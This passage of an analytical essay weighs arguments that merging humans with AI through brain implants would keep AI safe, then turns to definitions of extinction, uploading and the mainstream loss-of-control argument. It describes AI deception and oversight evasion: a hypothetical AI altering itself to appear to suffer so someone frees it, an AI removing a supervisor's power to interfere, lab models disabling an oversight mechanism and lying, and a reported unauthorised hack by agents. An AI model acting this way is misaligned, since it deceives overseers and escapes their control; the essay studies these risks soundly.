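A fast AI also doesn't have to wait for its supervisor. Musk told Urban that if the connection is too slow, "The AI is just going to go by itself". Competition would discourage companies from making the AI wait. The Conversation's *Merging our brains with machines won't stop the rise of the robots*, a reply to Musk's speech in Dubai, also questioned what the human brain would contribute to the pairing.

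An AI with goals of its own would have a stronger reason not to wait, because a person who can overrule it may stop it from achieving those goals. It would do better to remove the person's power to interfere. From this, niplav concludes that merging helps only if the AI is already aligned or is not the kind of system that pursues a goal as far as it can. If the AI is already aligned, people don't need the link to make it safe.

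The link could also give a misaligned AI a way to influence the person using it. Urban, who is hopeful about brain interfaces, warned in Wait But Why that a hacker might use one to change someone's thoughts, identity or vote without the person knowing. He was thinking of human criminals and terrorists, but an AI already connected to the brain would not have to break in. niplav points out that people have had long practice at resisting manipulation through speech, because their ancestors lived among others who tried it, but have had none at resisting interference with their neurons.

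A device that only reads from the brain would avoid most of this danger, although the AI would still learn a lot about its user's psychology. But the user would have to follow the AI's work by eye and ear, as people do now, and would lose much of the speed that was supposed to make supervision better. The AI might also still mislead them. In one of niplav's examples, an AI that understands the tools people use to inspect it alters itself so that they appear to show it suffering, to get somebody to set it free.

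A successful merger, as Musk describes it, would make this problem worse. He told Urban that people would not hand work to the new layer, because "it's you". Supervisors are useful because they can treat an idea as someone else's and ask whether it is any good. People who experienced the AI's suggestions as their own thoughts would have no particular reason to check them, and if they did, they might use the AI to do it.

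### Spreading the power

The "democratization of intelligence" that Musk described to Axios in 2018 was meant to spread power. He had made the same point to Urban by joking that a single Superman with Hitler's personality would be a disaster, but that there would be no problem if everyone came from the planet Krypton. Urban interpreted this to mean that millions of people who each controlled a little of the world's AI would keep one another in check.

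This is a serious reply to the danger of people gaining a monopoly, but it does much less about AI systems that their users cannot control. If a million people each had an AI that didn't obey them, power would not be spread among them. Musk allowed for this when he said the outcome would be one many people wanted "to the degree that" AI was linked to human will.

Even if every AI obeyed its user, spreading the power would help only if the users could stop one another from doing harm. Suppose that any single user could cause a catastrophe that the rest could not prevent, and that each has a probability *p* of doing so in a given year. With *N* users acting independently, the chance of a catastrophe that year is

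1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If *p* is one in a billion, the chance is about one in a million with 1,000 users and 63 per cent with a billion. These numbers are invented, and the result would be very different if defence were easier than attack, because the billion users could also act as defenders. But neither Musk nor Urban gave a reason to expect defence to be easier. Urban did acknowledge a related problem, that OpenAI's plan to publish every discovery would help bad people as well as good ones.

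It is also unclear how much power the users would have. Urban expected the implant to connect each brain to a customised AI in the cloud, running on the computers of a company that could change every customer's AI overnight. If the customised AIs were all versions of one model, they might also share its faults, and so might not have the variety of goals that Urban hoped for.

Surgery seems an odd way to make AI widely available. OpenAI's original plan did not require it, and hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots without it. An implant that cost much more than a chatbot would probably reach fewer people.

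### Is surgery the right precaution?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), an influential book on the dangers of advanced AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that healthy people were unlikely to use brain-computer interfaces widely any time soon. Implants can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline, and in one study, patients with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes deep in their brains lost some verbal fluency and verbal memory. A severely disabled person might reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit in return. Bostrom argued that people could get most of the benefits, including internet access, more safely by using their eyes and hands.

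Bostrom also argued that a faster input would do little for thinking unless the rest of the brain could make sense of the data. By the estimate he used, the eye already sends nearly ten million bits per second, and a large part of the brain is devoted to interpreting them. Upgrading all the parts of the brain that would have to keep up would amount to building an artificial brain. He argued that anyone who could do that would not need to put it in a person, since "a computer might as well have a metal casing as one of bone". *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to the book, concludes more broadly that most of the routes to superintelligence, including brain interfaces, probably lead to machine superintelligence in the end.

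niplav points out that people have cited this chapter against Musk for something it doesn't discuss. Bostrom was asking whether interfaces would *produce* superintelligence, not whether they would make an AI safer. An implant too weak to make anybody superintelligent might conceivably still help with supervision. But Bostrom's argument that eyes and hands will do nearly as well is a good objection to that use too, and ultrasound or other methods that avoid surgery would answer only his medical worries.

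Russell is more optimistic about the technology. In *Human Compatible* he notes that the brain is very good at learning to use new equipment, such as a robot arm or a cochlear implant (an electronic device that restores some hearing). Engineers may therefore be able to add memory or new communication channels without understanding how the brain uses them. But if people must have brain operations merely to survive their own technology, he writes, "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line".

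Musk could agree with all of this. In 2015 he told Urban that if people built AI more intelligent than themselves, they would "win the Darwin Award, collectively", a mock prize for people who die through their own foolishness. He argues for Neuralink because he thinks people will make that mistake anyway. Dean Ball makes a similar argument in Hyperdimensional. He does not know whether any technology will let humans keep pace with AI, but thinks they may lose their primacy if they do not try.

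Russell's remark is therefore a reason to look for the mistake before giving everyone implants, but it is not a refutation. Russell thinks the mistake is giving machines fixed objectives. If companies will not change that practice, there is no obvious reason to expect them to hold back their AI until people have implants.

Urban also objected that even a connected person would think far more slowly than a computer. Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but insisted that it was "directionally correct", and asked why anyone would go in any other direction. One reason is that time and money spent on implants are not available for other work. niplav would prioritize interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system, because it is likely to be useful in many different situations. After collecting the arguments, niplav raised their estimate of the value of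 BCI research for alignment by a factor of about 1.5, but still preferred interpretability.

### Which would come first?

A link can help control superintelligence only if it is ready in time. Musk told Urban, "The pace of progress in this direction matters a lot", and did not want superintelligence to get too far ahead of a merged interface. In 2017 he thought people without disabilities would be able to use one in about eight to ten years, or around 2025 to 2027, depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked for patients. The technologist and author Ramez Naam told Urban it might be 50 years before people began getting implants for reasons other than disability, but said he hoped he was wrong.

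Musk's estimate now looks much too optimistic. Neuralink's device is still in trials with severely disabled patients, and Musk wants thousands of them to have used it for years before he considers augmenting healthy people. If AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence by about 2031, as he predicted in July 2026, it will probably do so before Neuralink augments healthy people.

One response is to develop brain-computer interfaces faster. Trent McConaghy proposes this as an answer to AI risk in his slides *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, and calls it "bci/acc", for BCI acceleration. He also notes that market forces are increasing the computing power behind AI, so the interfaces would have to catch up with a technology that is itself accelerating. They must also pass human trials, and it takes years to learn an implant's long-term effects on the brain.

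A superintelligent AI might itself invent a good brain-computer interface soon after it arrived. But people would be unwise to let it design one unless it were acting for their benefit, in which case it would already be safe.

### Brain data as evidence about values

A narrower proposal is to record people's brain activity and use it to teach AI systems what people value. Companies already train AI on people's ratings of its answers, but a rating contains very little information. Someone who gives two answers the same score may have found one faintly disturbing, and a brain recording might reveal this. Ball suggests that an AI with enough brain data might express a person's desires better than the person can.

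This is very different from merging. A few thousand volunteers might provide the recordings, perhaps without surgery, and everyone else could benefit from an AI trained on them without wearing a device. Data would pass only from people to the AI, so the AI would gain no access to anyone's neurons. Nobody would have to keep up with the AI while it worked. niplav cites a 2021 post by a writer called Robbo that makes the same distinction, listing "Alignment Aid" separately from "Merge" and "Enhancement" among the ways BCIs could help.

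The proposal depends on finding values in the recordings. niplav doubts that the brain contains a clear list of ultimate goals, separate from its plans and habits, and cites a 2021 paper by Hayden and Niv for the view that values may have no single location in the brain. Signals of desire could also mislead an AI. A man trying to stop smoking may respond strongly to a cigarette, and an AI that took this as his real preference would keep offering him one. The unspoken words and cancelled actions that Jiang describes could be misleading too. To learn what people value, an AI would need to know which impulses they stand by, and asking them is still the simplest way to find out.

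Training an AI to produce a particular brain signal would be riskier than using brain recordings as one source of evidence among several, because the AI might discover a strange image or phrase that produced the signal in people who did not approve of the outcome. Brain data also does not settle how a machine should weigh one person's preferences against another's, a question Russell raises in *Human Compatible*. People would need strong legal protection before handing over such recordings. Ball asks what a subpoena would mean if courts could demand data about what was going on in someone's mind.

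Results from 2026 are encouraging for recording brain activity, but they offer little evidence about whether implants could detect a person's values. Neuralink reused most of one participant's decoding model for another, which suggests that what researchers learn from one brain can carry over to the next, at least for the kind of control its implants provide. But detecting that a woman intends to move a cursor left is much easier than detecting what kind of future she would want for her grandchildren, and nobody has shown that the same methods will work for both.

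### More intelligent researchers

People might also use technology to make alignment researchers more intelligent. Raising human mental ability by biological or technical means is called intelligence amplification. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argued for an international halt to superintelligence development in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), favour it alongside the halt. They think alignment is too hard for today's researchers and hope that more capable people could solve it.

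The augmented researchers would not have to match a superintelligent AI, because the halt would prevent anyone from building one until they had finished. They would not need to link their minds to AI either. If they succeeded, the AI they built would be safe for everybody, so nobody else would need to be augmented.

Bostrom made a similar proposal in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation in the same year as his book. He suggested first enhancing human thought, perhaps by genetic engineering, and improving institutions. He said this would not let people "keep up with the machines", because machines could eventually process far more information than any biological brain. He thought it would bring the machines sooner, since more intelligent people would make faster progress in computer science, but he preferred that more competent people be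 in charge when the machines arrived.

Whether this is a good trade depends on who gets the enhancement. niplav notes that researchers who make AI more powerful would want the enhancement as much as safety researchers would, and that if both groups gained equally, safety would be no further ahead. A company could supply only safety researchers, but it would have to turn away most of its customers. A halt would address this problem more directly, because the enhanced scientists would have no race to speed up.

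A halt would also allow time for human enhancement. Musk told Urban that he had chosen brain interfaces over genetics because a person takes about twenty years to grow up. "We just don't have that amount of time," he said. A child conceived with enhanced genes in 2026 would be ready to start a research career in the late 2040s. Alexandr Wang, who hopes to give his future children implants, would face a similar wait. A method that worked in adults would be faster, but no implant now in trials makes anyone better at mathematics.

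A more ambitious version would make a person so intelligent that they became the superintelligence. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) lists "augmentation" as one of four ways Bostrom considered to give a superintelligence acceptable motives. Augmentation starts with a mind that already has decent motives and raises its intelligence. This comes closest to what Musk seems to want from the "source of will", and it avoids the problem of making a separate machine care about people. But a brain altered that drastically might not keep its old motives, and niplav worries that augmented people could become "drunk with power".

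niplav also mentions whole-brain emulations, a form of mind uploading. They would largely share human values, and if they ran faster than biological brains, they could do years of alignment research in months. Better brain interfaces might speed their development by helping scientists understand the brain. Russell rejects the idea in a single sentence of *Human Compatible*. He groups it with methods that guarantee people will not understand how their AI works, and calls it "obviously a bad idea". An emulation of a trustworthy scientist might deserve some of the trust that people had placed in the scientist, but they would have to decide how much without being able to check its reasoning.

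The AI field may lack what niplav calls wisdom more than it lacks intelligence. niplav observes that the people building ever more powerful AI are already very intelligent, yet if the warnings about AI are right, they are doing something they would reject on reflection. But wisdom may not be a separate quality, and these researchers may simply not have met the arguments or had time to think them through. In that case, greater intelligence might change their minds; otherwise, it would help them build dangerous AI sooner.

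## Would merged humans have survived or died out?

Suppose merging works, and in a thousand years the heirs of today's implant patients are flourishing alongside AI. Whether humanity has survived depends on what we count as its survival. We could mean the survival of the biological species, *Homo sapiens*; of particular people, such as a woman who wants to see the future herself; or of something people value, such as consciousness or science, no matter who has it. Merging could preserve any one of these and lose the others.

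### What counts as extinction

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave an influential definition of an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition does not mention the human species. Uploads would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth, so they could replace every biological human without this counting as an existential disaster.

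Bostrom's four kinds of existential disaster also include the "crunch", in which people go on living but never develop into posthumanity. His examples include a world government that permanently stops progress. A permanent ban on merging that closed off every other route to posthumanity might therefore count as an existential disaster, even if the people living under it were long-lived and content.

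He did not think becoming posthuman was enough, though. In one disaster he describes, an uploaded person improves their own mind until nobody can compete with them, then stops anyone else from uploading. In another, evolution gradually eliminates the things people value. Robin Hanson's economy of competing uploads might be an example.

Bostrom did not always keep to his definition. In the same paper he called an existential risk one where "humankind as a whole is imperiled". IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* points out that this concerns only our species, whereas "Earth-originating intelligent life" could include many others. Bostrom also listed the annihilation of humankind by a superintelligence among the disasters in which intelligent life goes extinct. But the superintelligence would be intelligent and from Earth, so if it survived, intelligent life would not be extinct.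 The disaster would still be existential if the AI did nothing worthwhile with the future, because intelligent life's potential would be lost. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* refers to the potential for "desirable future development", which makes it clearer that the definition depends on a judgement about what is good.

Émile Torres separates the fate of the species from the question of what replaces it. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguished three kinds of extinction:

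- Terminal extinction: *Homo sapiens* dies out forever.
- Final extinction: *Homo sapiens* dies out forever and leaves no successors.
- Normative extinction: *Homo sapiens* has successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

An AI that killed everyone and then made paperclips forever would cause terminal extinction. It would not cause final extinction, because the AI would be humanity's successor, but nearly everyone would call the outcome normative extinction.

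These distinctions matter because two people who both say they oppose human extinction can want opposite things. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, cites the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who use "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, "even if they are non-biological". Someone who uses the word this way could work to replace *Homo sapiens* and sincerely claim to be preventing human extinction.

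The meaning of "humanity" matters here, as well as the survival of the species. The philosopher Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* would survive, but without complex language, art or science, and many people would say that humanity had ended. She suggests that "humanity" may refer to human abilities, achievements and flourishing, in which case it could continue without any humans.

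Finneron-Burns also mentions a version without the virus, in which people become so dependent on technology that they lose their intelligence. The mildest kind of merging carries this danger. People who let chatbots do all their thinking would remain biologically human, have children and face no danger of terminal extinction, but they might lose much of what made the species worth saving.

### An implant, a new brain and an upload

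A person with an implant is still a member of *Homo sapiens*. An implant does not alter her genes, and her children will be born without one. If everyone on Earth had an implant, the species would be no closer to extinction than if everyone had a pacemaker. In one of Torres's examples, posthumans with brain-computer interfaces do supplant the species, but they are also genetically engineered, and it is the genetic change that makes them a new species.

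Gradual replacement of the brain is harder to classify. If surgeons replaced a man's brain tissue with electronics, a little at a time, over twenty years, the rest of his body would still be human and he could still father ordinary children. If every adult went through this, *Homo sapiens* would survive, but perhaps only as a stage that people pass through in childhood. The species would die out if people stopped having biological children.

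Uploads have no bodies and cannot have biological children. If everyone uploaded and no biological humans remained, that would be terminal extinction. It would not be final extinction, because the uploads would be successors. It might be normative extinction, depending on what the uploads were like, and above all on whether they were conscious. That would be hard to check, because a computer that accurately reproduced the workings of a brain would also reproduce whatever makes people say they are conscious. It would say it was conscious whether or not that was true.

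| Case | Terminal extinction | Final extinction | Normative extinction | Existential disaster under Bostrom's 2002 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets an implant | No | No | No | No, unless implants permanently stunt people |
| Every adult's brain is gradually replaced | No, while biological children are born | No | Partly, if the adults are no longer conscious | Only if it drastically curtails their potential |
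| Everyone uploads and nobody stays behind | Yes | No | Yes, if the uploads are not conscious | Only if it drastically curtails their potential |
| Some people upload and others stay | No | No | No | Possible, for example if one upload takes over |

The table doesn't show whether the people who merged would still be alive, which is a separate question from whether the species survives. Nearly all living humans die and are replaced over about a century, and the species continues. If uploading works as its supporters hope, people might also live on after the species has ended.

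### Would the same person survive?

Bostrom defined a successful upload as one that preserves the original mind's "memories, skills, values, and consciousness". An upload might have all of these and still not be the original person. The philosopher Susan Schneider has argued that merging with AI could end the person who merges. Copying is the simplest example of how this might happen.

Suppose a clinic scans a woman called Anna without harming her and uses the scan to start an upload, which remembers her childhood and believes that it is Anna. Anna goes home. If the clinic called the next day to say that the upload was working well and that someone would come to kill her painlessly, she would object. Now suppose the scan destroys her brain. The upload is exactly the same as before, and the only difference is that no woman goes home from the clinic.

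Saying that Anna became the upload raises a logical problem. If Anna before the scan were identical to both the woman who went home and the upload, then the woman and the upload would be identical to each other. They are not, since the clinic could switch off the upload without affecting the woman. So Anna cannot be identical to both, and the woman has the better claim to be Anna. If the clinic had destroyed Anna's brain and started two uploads, neither would have a better claim than the other.

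Derek Parfit, who wrote about both identity and extinction in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), thought that what matters may be psychological continuity rather than identity. A person has this continuity with someone in the future who remembers their experiences, carries out their intentions and has much the same character. Two uploads could both be continuous with Anna in this way, even though they could not both *be* her. On Parfit's view, she would then have lost little that she had reason to care about, and there would be little point in asking which upload was really her.

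Parfit's view is encouraging for people who want to upload, but less so for people who want to keep up with superintelligent AI. Psychological continuity depends on connections that can grow weaker. After thirty years of upgrades, a man might have no interest in his children, no use for his old memories, and ways of thinking his earlier self could not have followed. Hardly any of the original man would be left, even though he might never have lost consciousness or gone through anything like death. Weaker connections aren't always a loss, since something similar happens between the ages of five and eighty, and most people don't regard growing up as a tragedy. But an upgrade can, without killing a person, remove much of what they wanted to preserve.

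### Replacing the brain slowly

Defenders of gradual replacement think it avoids the problem with copying, because Anna would not wake up beside a duplicate. She would go about her life while tiny devices replaced her neurons one by one, each doing exactly what the neuron had done. Replacing a single neuron would not kill her, since people lose neurons all the time. If replacing one more never kills her, she should survive the replacement of them all.

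Write S(k) for "Anna survives the replacement of k neurons", and let n be the number of neurons in her brain. The argument is then:

S(0) is true. For every k, if S(k) is true, so is S(k + 1). Therefore S(n) is true.

This argument is valid, but so is the argument that a heap of sand remains a heap no matter how many grains are removed one at a time. Either one more neuron makes the difference at some point, or survival comes in degrees and Anna gradually has less of it. The argument about Anna doesn't rule out the second possibility.

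A better defence is that Anna would be thinking, talking and making plans throughout, and would presumably notice if she were disappearing. A sceptic could reply that she would say she felt fine in any case, because the devices do whatever her neurons would have done. But it would be very strange for her experience to fade while she went on sincerely describing it as vivid. This is a fairly good reason to think that consciousness would survive, though it does not prove that it would still be hers.

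Gradual replacement can also produce duplicates. If a surgeon kept each piece of Anna's brain as it came out and reassembled the pieces in another body, one woman would have Anna's uninterrupted history, the other would have her original brain, and both would claim to be Anna. Anyone who thinks that replacing her brain over twenty years preserves her, but replacing it in an hour kills her, also has to explain why speed matters when the result is the same machine.

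The strongest argument that a person would survive merging assumes that each device does exactly what the old neuron did. A brain made of such devices would be no more intelligent than before, so this argument also gives the least support to the claim that humans must merge with AI. The brain might run faster, which would help, but keeping up with superintelligence would presumably take more than speed. Bostrom mentions adding computing resources or streamlining the mind's architecture, which would change how the person thinks. The more such changes improve her chances against AI, the less the argument supports her survival, because it relies on nothing about her having changed.

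### Is a painless extinction bad?

Whether uploading kills people affects how bad the end of the species would be. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. People who hold what Torres calls an equivalence view think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths along the way. They would see nothing bad in the species disappearing because everyone freely chose not to have children.

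On a further-loss view, it is also bad that no humans exist afterwards. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because only the second war would prevent everything people might still achieve.

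Suppose eight billion people voluntarily upload over a century. Someone with an equivalence view has nothing to object to if uploading preserves them. But if it kills them without anyone noticing, eight billion people die prematurely, which is one of the worst events imaginable. Someone with a further-loss view might be less troubled by those deaths if the uploads were conscious and carried on with science and art, because much of the loss that worried Parfit would not occur. They might still consider it a catastrophe if the uploads were not conscious.

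Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and has some sympathy for further-loss views. The equivalence view limits Torres's criticism of merging, because it implies that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* would not in itself be bad if everyone merged willingly and nobody died. The objection would have to be that people would die, be forced to merge, or be left behind. Torres does make these objections, and they are stronger than just calling the merger "extinction."

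### Welcoming the successors

Some people hold the successor view, that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place. According to Torres, Moravec predicted a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Moravec described himself as someone "who cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century". The computer scientist Richard Sutton has also argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not fear it.

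In a 2017 paper that Torres quotes, the philosopher Derek Shiller gives what he calls a "speculative" argument for engineering human extinction. He says that if people can provide a much better world for future generations by making a comparatively small sacrifice, they have a strong moral reason to do so, and that replacing humans with artificial creatures that have better lives might be a way to do this.

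Shiller's conclusion depends on how much people would have to give up. If the last generation simply had no children, those who wanted children would go without them and lose the hope of continuing what they cared about. Finneron-Burns discusses the philosopher Johann Frick's view that cherishing something does not commit anyone to wanting more instances of it. By the same reasoning, it need not commit anyone to replacing it with something better. For example, a father who learned that he could exchange his daughter for a happier child would not feel a strong moral reason to consider it.

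Page, a co-founder of Google, is the best-known holder of the successor view in the technology industry. According to Torres, Page believes that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in the evolution of the cosmos, and that things will almost certainly turn out well if people leave digital minds free. Torres elsewhere cites *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book by the physicist Max Tegmark, as the source of these words, so they are Tegmark's account of Page's position.

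Musk and Page fell out over this. By Musk's account, Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone prejudiced in favour of his own species, because he wanted to protect humans from digital minds. The accusation would be fair against somebody who thought a conscious machine's suffering didn't matter, but it is much weaker against somebody who only objects to being replaced. That person may still think machines matter as much as humans, just as a woman may think her neighbour's children matter as much as her own and still refuse to give them her house.

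Arena's essay, which discusses Musk's boot loader posts, makes a gentler case for successors. The essayist compares humanity to the immigrants at Ellis Island who left their old cultures to give their children a better life, and imagines aliens who reach Earth in 10,000 years and find only superintelligent AI. The essayist thinks human life might still have had a meaning, because "man evolved to mine the silicon" and so produced minds that could find whatever meaning the universe contains.

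The essay also provides a good objection through the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment, in which people learn that aliens bred them for food. They would know what human life was for, but few would accept this as its meaning. A purpose must be worthwhile to give life meaning, and an AI that was not conscious could hardly appreciate any meaning it found. Most of the immigrants also had living grandchildren to visit, whereas the aliens in the essay's own scenario find no humans.

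The successor view and the wish to merge are easy to confuse because both involve a future full of digital minds, but someone who wants to merge wants to be there. Moravec's successors would be a success on his terms even if nobody alive today became one of them. A man who hopes to upload himself would consider that a failure. Arena's essayist treats merging as a separate and "more crowd-pleasing" prospect.

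The same person may hope both that humans merge with AI and that AI eventually replaces them. Torres writes that Page imagined humans eventually merging with AI, in a world where many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources "and the best would win". If the winners were machines that had never been human, merging would only have delayed humanity's replacement. Altman wanted humans and AI to be on one team because he feared conflict between species, but the competition Page described would continue after people had merged.

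### Torres's charge against Altman

Torres made the most direct accusation in 2026, calling Altman a "pro-extinctionist" in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*. Torres argues that in Altman's good outcome people upload their minds, and that *Homo sapiens* would then be gone because uploads would be a different species. Torres concludes that Altman is telling people that "the only way for humanity to avoid extinction is to go extinct".

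Torres's own terms resolve this apparent contradiction. Someone can consistently want to upload everyone, which would avoid final extinction by bringing about terminal extinction. Torres is right that many people would be horrified to learn that "survival" meant this. The charge that Altman means it in this sense needs three further claims.

The first is that a successful merge has to mean uploading. Altman's remark in 2016 that he would love to upload his brain is a real reason to suspect that he had this in mind. But when he gave examples of the merge a year later, he named electrodes in the brain and close friendship with a chatbot. Torres reasonably objects that friendship with a chatbot isn't a true merge, but electrodes would be one, and they would leave the species intact. Torres also argues that AI cannot become biological, so people could form "one team" with it only by becoming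 digital. But members of a team can belong to different species, as a shepherd and a sheepdog do, though Altman invited Torres's reading by describing the problem as a conflict between species.

The charge also holds only if everyone uploads or the remaining humans die out. Altman has not said that either would happen. In his 2017 essay, humanity fades into "an evolutionary tree branch" if it does not work out a successful merge. Truthdig applies those words to people who refuse to merge while others go ahead, a situation Altman does not discuss in the essay.

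Finally, Torres's conclusion that Altman wants humanity to go extinct requires that uploads not count as human. They don't count if "human" means *Homo sapiens*, but they do on the wider definition that Greaves and MacAskill use. Torres is entitled to the narrower definition, which is closer to ordinary usage, but the conclusion then depends partly on that choice.

The claim about enslavement is less well supported. Truthdig quotes Altman's remark from 2016 that "any version without a merge will have conflict," in which "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". He was describing a future without a merge, and the AI might be the one enslaved. Yet Truthdig goes on to say that according to Altman, people who don't merge will be enslaved by the AI and by the people who did. The July 2026 article goes further and makes the enslavement part of his best case. A fair account would present the danger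 to unmerged people after a partial merge as Torres's inference. Altman's fear of conflict could support that inference, and Warwick expected cyborgs to look down on everyone else.

A more recent remark also counts against the idea that Altman wants to leave most people behind. He told *The New Yorker* in 2026 that winning meant "people crazy uplevel" and "the insane sci-fi future comes true for all of us". Torres takes this as further evidence that he wants everyone to become a disembodied mind. The words are vague enough to include that, but they could also refer to better medicine and longer lives, and "all of us" describes a future for everyone, not just billionaires. Altman may be insincere or wrong about who would benefit.

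The meaning of "pro-extinctionist" also shifts a little. In the Canadian Journal of Bioethics, Torres says that the most influential pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Altman doesn't say this in these texts, where he presents the merge as a way for people to avoid fading away. In Truthdig, the term means someone who thinks posthumans should replace humanity, which describes Page and Moravec much better than Altman. Altman might fit this definition if he wants everyone to upload, but he might simply not care whether the biological species continues, which is different from wanting it to end.

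### Nectome and the Yudkowsky quotations

Torres supports the charge with a story about Nectome, a company that wanted to preserve people's brains. In the 2023 article, Torres wrote that Altman was one of 25 people who signed up in 2018 to have their brains preserved, and MIT Technology Review reported that he was "pretty sure minds will be digitized in his lifetime". By July 2026, Torres was writing that Altman had signed up to have his brain "uploaded" when he died, and was "already taking steps to become an AI himself".

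A preserved brain is dead tissue that somebody might be able to scan one day. Uploading it would mean turning it into a working mind, which nobody knows how to do. The story shows that Altman took uploading seriously enough to want the option for himself, but not that he wanted anyone else to do it.

The same article quotes Yudkowsky to show that even people who warn about AI expect a digital future. He describes a "happy future" in which people have become digital beings, who might then "clear all the humans off the earth" and turn it into a park. By Torres's account, people in this future have already become the digital beings, so the clearing may be more like everyone moving out than a massacre. In the quoted passage, Yudkowsky does not say what would happen to someone who preferred to stay.

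In the other quotation, Yudkowsky is willing to sacrifice "all of humanity" to create superintelligent AIs, if that were the only reliable way to do it. He does not claim that anyone faces this choice, and he has campaigned against building superintelligence with present methods. Still, the quotation supports part of what Torres says, because it suggests that Yudkowsky would rank the right kind of successors above the survival of the species if he had to choose. Many people who agree with him about the danger of AI would not make that choice.

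### What transhumanists reply

Transhumanists can reply that refusing to change, even to avoid extinction, would also be a loss. Torres quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote in *The Precipice* that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy". Bostrom thought that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might be an existential catastrophe.

This is a good argument against forbidding change forever, but it isn't a reason to change this century or to change because AI is coming. A species that expects to last a million years can wait a few hundred years while it finds out whether uploads are conscious.

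In 2002, Bostrom considered a reply to this: many people alive then wanted to live to become posthuman themselves, so a good future may have to include as many of them as possible. If so, even a smooth transition eighty years later would be a disaster, because nearly everyone alive in 2002 would have died, unless someone had found a way to extend or preserve their lives. Bostrom left open whether to give people now living this special importance. The idea conflicts sharply with the successor view because it values particular people and not just whatever comes after them. But it also creates a reason to hurry, which would make mistakes more likely.

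Transhumanists can also point out that people have always changed themselves with tools. Torres agrees and counts stone tools, pacemakers and cochlear implants as enhancements of the human body, but distinguishes technology that improves human life from technology that replaces it with something else. An implant that restores hearing clearly improves human life, while an upload probably replaces it. Gradual replacement might cross that line without anyone noticing when, which is why its defenders, unlike its critics, find it reassuring.

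Their simplest reply is that nobody has to go extinct, because posthumans and ordinary humans could live side by side. Torres concedes that this is possible, though the posthumans might keep humans in pens like sheep or in their homes like dogs. Coexistence would prevent terminal extinction, but only as long as the posthumans left humans enough land, food and energy to live on. People who had stayed biological would have little power to make them do so.

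## How the claim relates to the mainstream argument about extinction

The best-known warnings that AI could kill everyone do not mention merging with it. Their argument starts from premises much like those of the merge claim but leads to different advice, so a person can find the warnings convincing and see no reason to get an implant.

### The argument in steps

The mainstream argument has four steps:

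1. AI systems become more capable than people.
2. Their goals are not reliably the ones their makers intended.
3. They gain the means to resist correction.
4. People lose control of them for good, and may die.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, sets out similar conditions. For people to lose control, AI systems would have to be able to undermine it, tend to use that ability, and work in settings that gave them the chance. Losing control here means regaining it would be impossible or extremely costly.

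The relevant abilities include carrying out long plans, deceiving people, recognising a test, and copying oneself to other computers. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could not yet keep going for long enough without help. That summer about 700 agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The agents had coordinated a complicated attack that nobody had authorised, which made part of the February judgement look dated. But OpenAI moved to contain them once it found out, so people had not lost control in the sense Bengio and colleagues mean.

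Simple experiments show how a system can acquire the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. In another experiment, an AI trained on people's ratings of its answers became better at convincing them that it was right, but it wasn't right more often. Neither system was dangerous, but a far more capable one might acquire the wrong goal in the same way, and its makers might not notice until it was too powerful to correct. Penalising bad behaviour doesn't reliably solve the problem, because models sometimes learn to evade monitoring instead.

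There is also some evidence that AI systems can resist correction. In a laboratory test, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Because such an instruction strongly encourages misconduct, the test is weak evidence of how models ordinarily behave. Outside the laboratory, people may give AI systems the means to resist by connecting them to power grids, financial systems or AI research. Companies have an incentive to do this before their competitors. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times that "we are handing over more and more power" to AI.

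The step from losing control of AI to dying is the most speculative. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, has mentioned engineered viruses and devastating cyberattacks, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. An AI might use such weapons because it expected people to get in its way, even if it didn't hate them. But it might leave people alive if it could get what it wanted while ignoring them. Bengio and colleagues describe possible outcomes ranging from marginalisation to extinction.

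### Public warnings since 2023

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and business leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that called on the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority", as it should with nuclear war and pandemics. The signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

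The sentence contains no argument, probability or remedy. Someone who put the risk at 1 per cent could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 90 per cent. The signatures show that many prominent people took the danger seriously, but not that they agreed about how likely it was or what to do.

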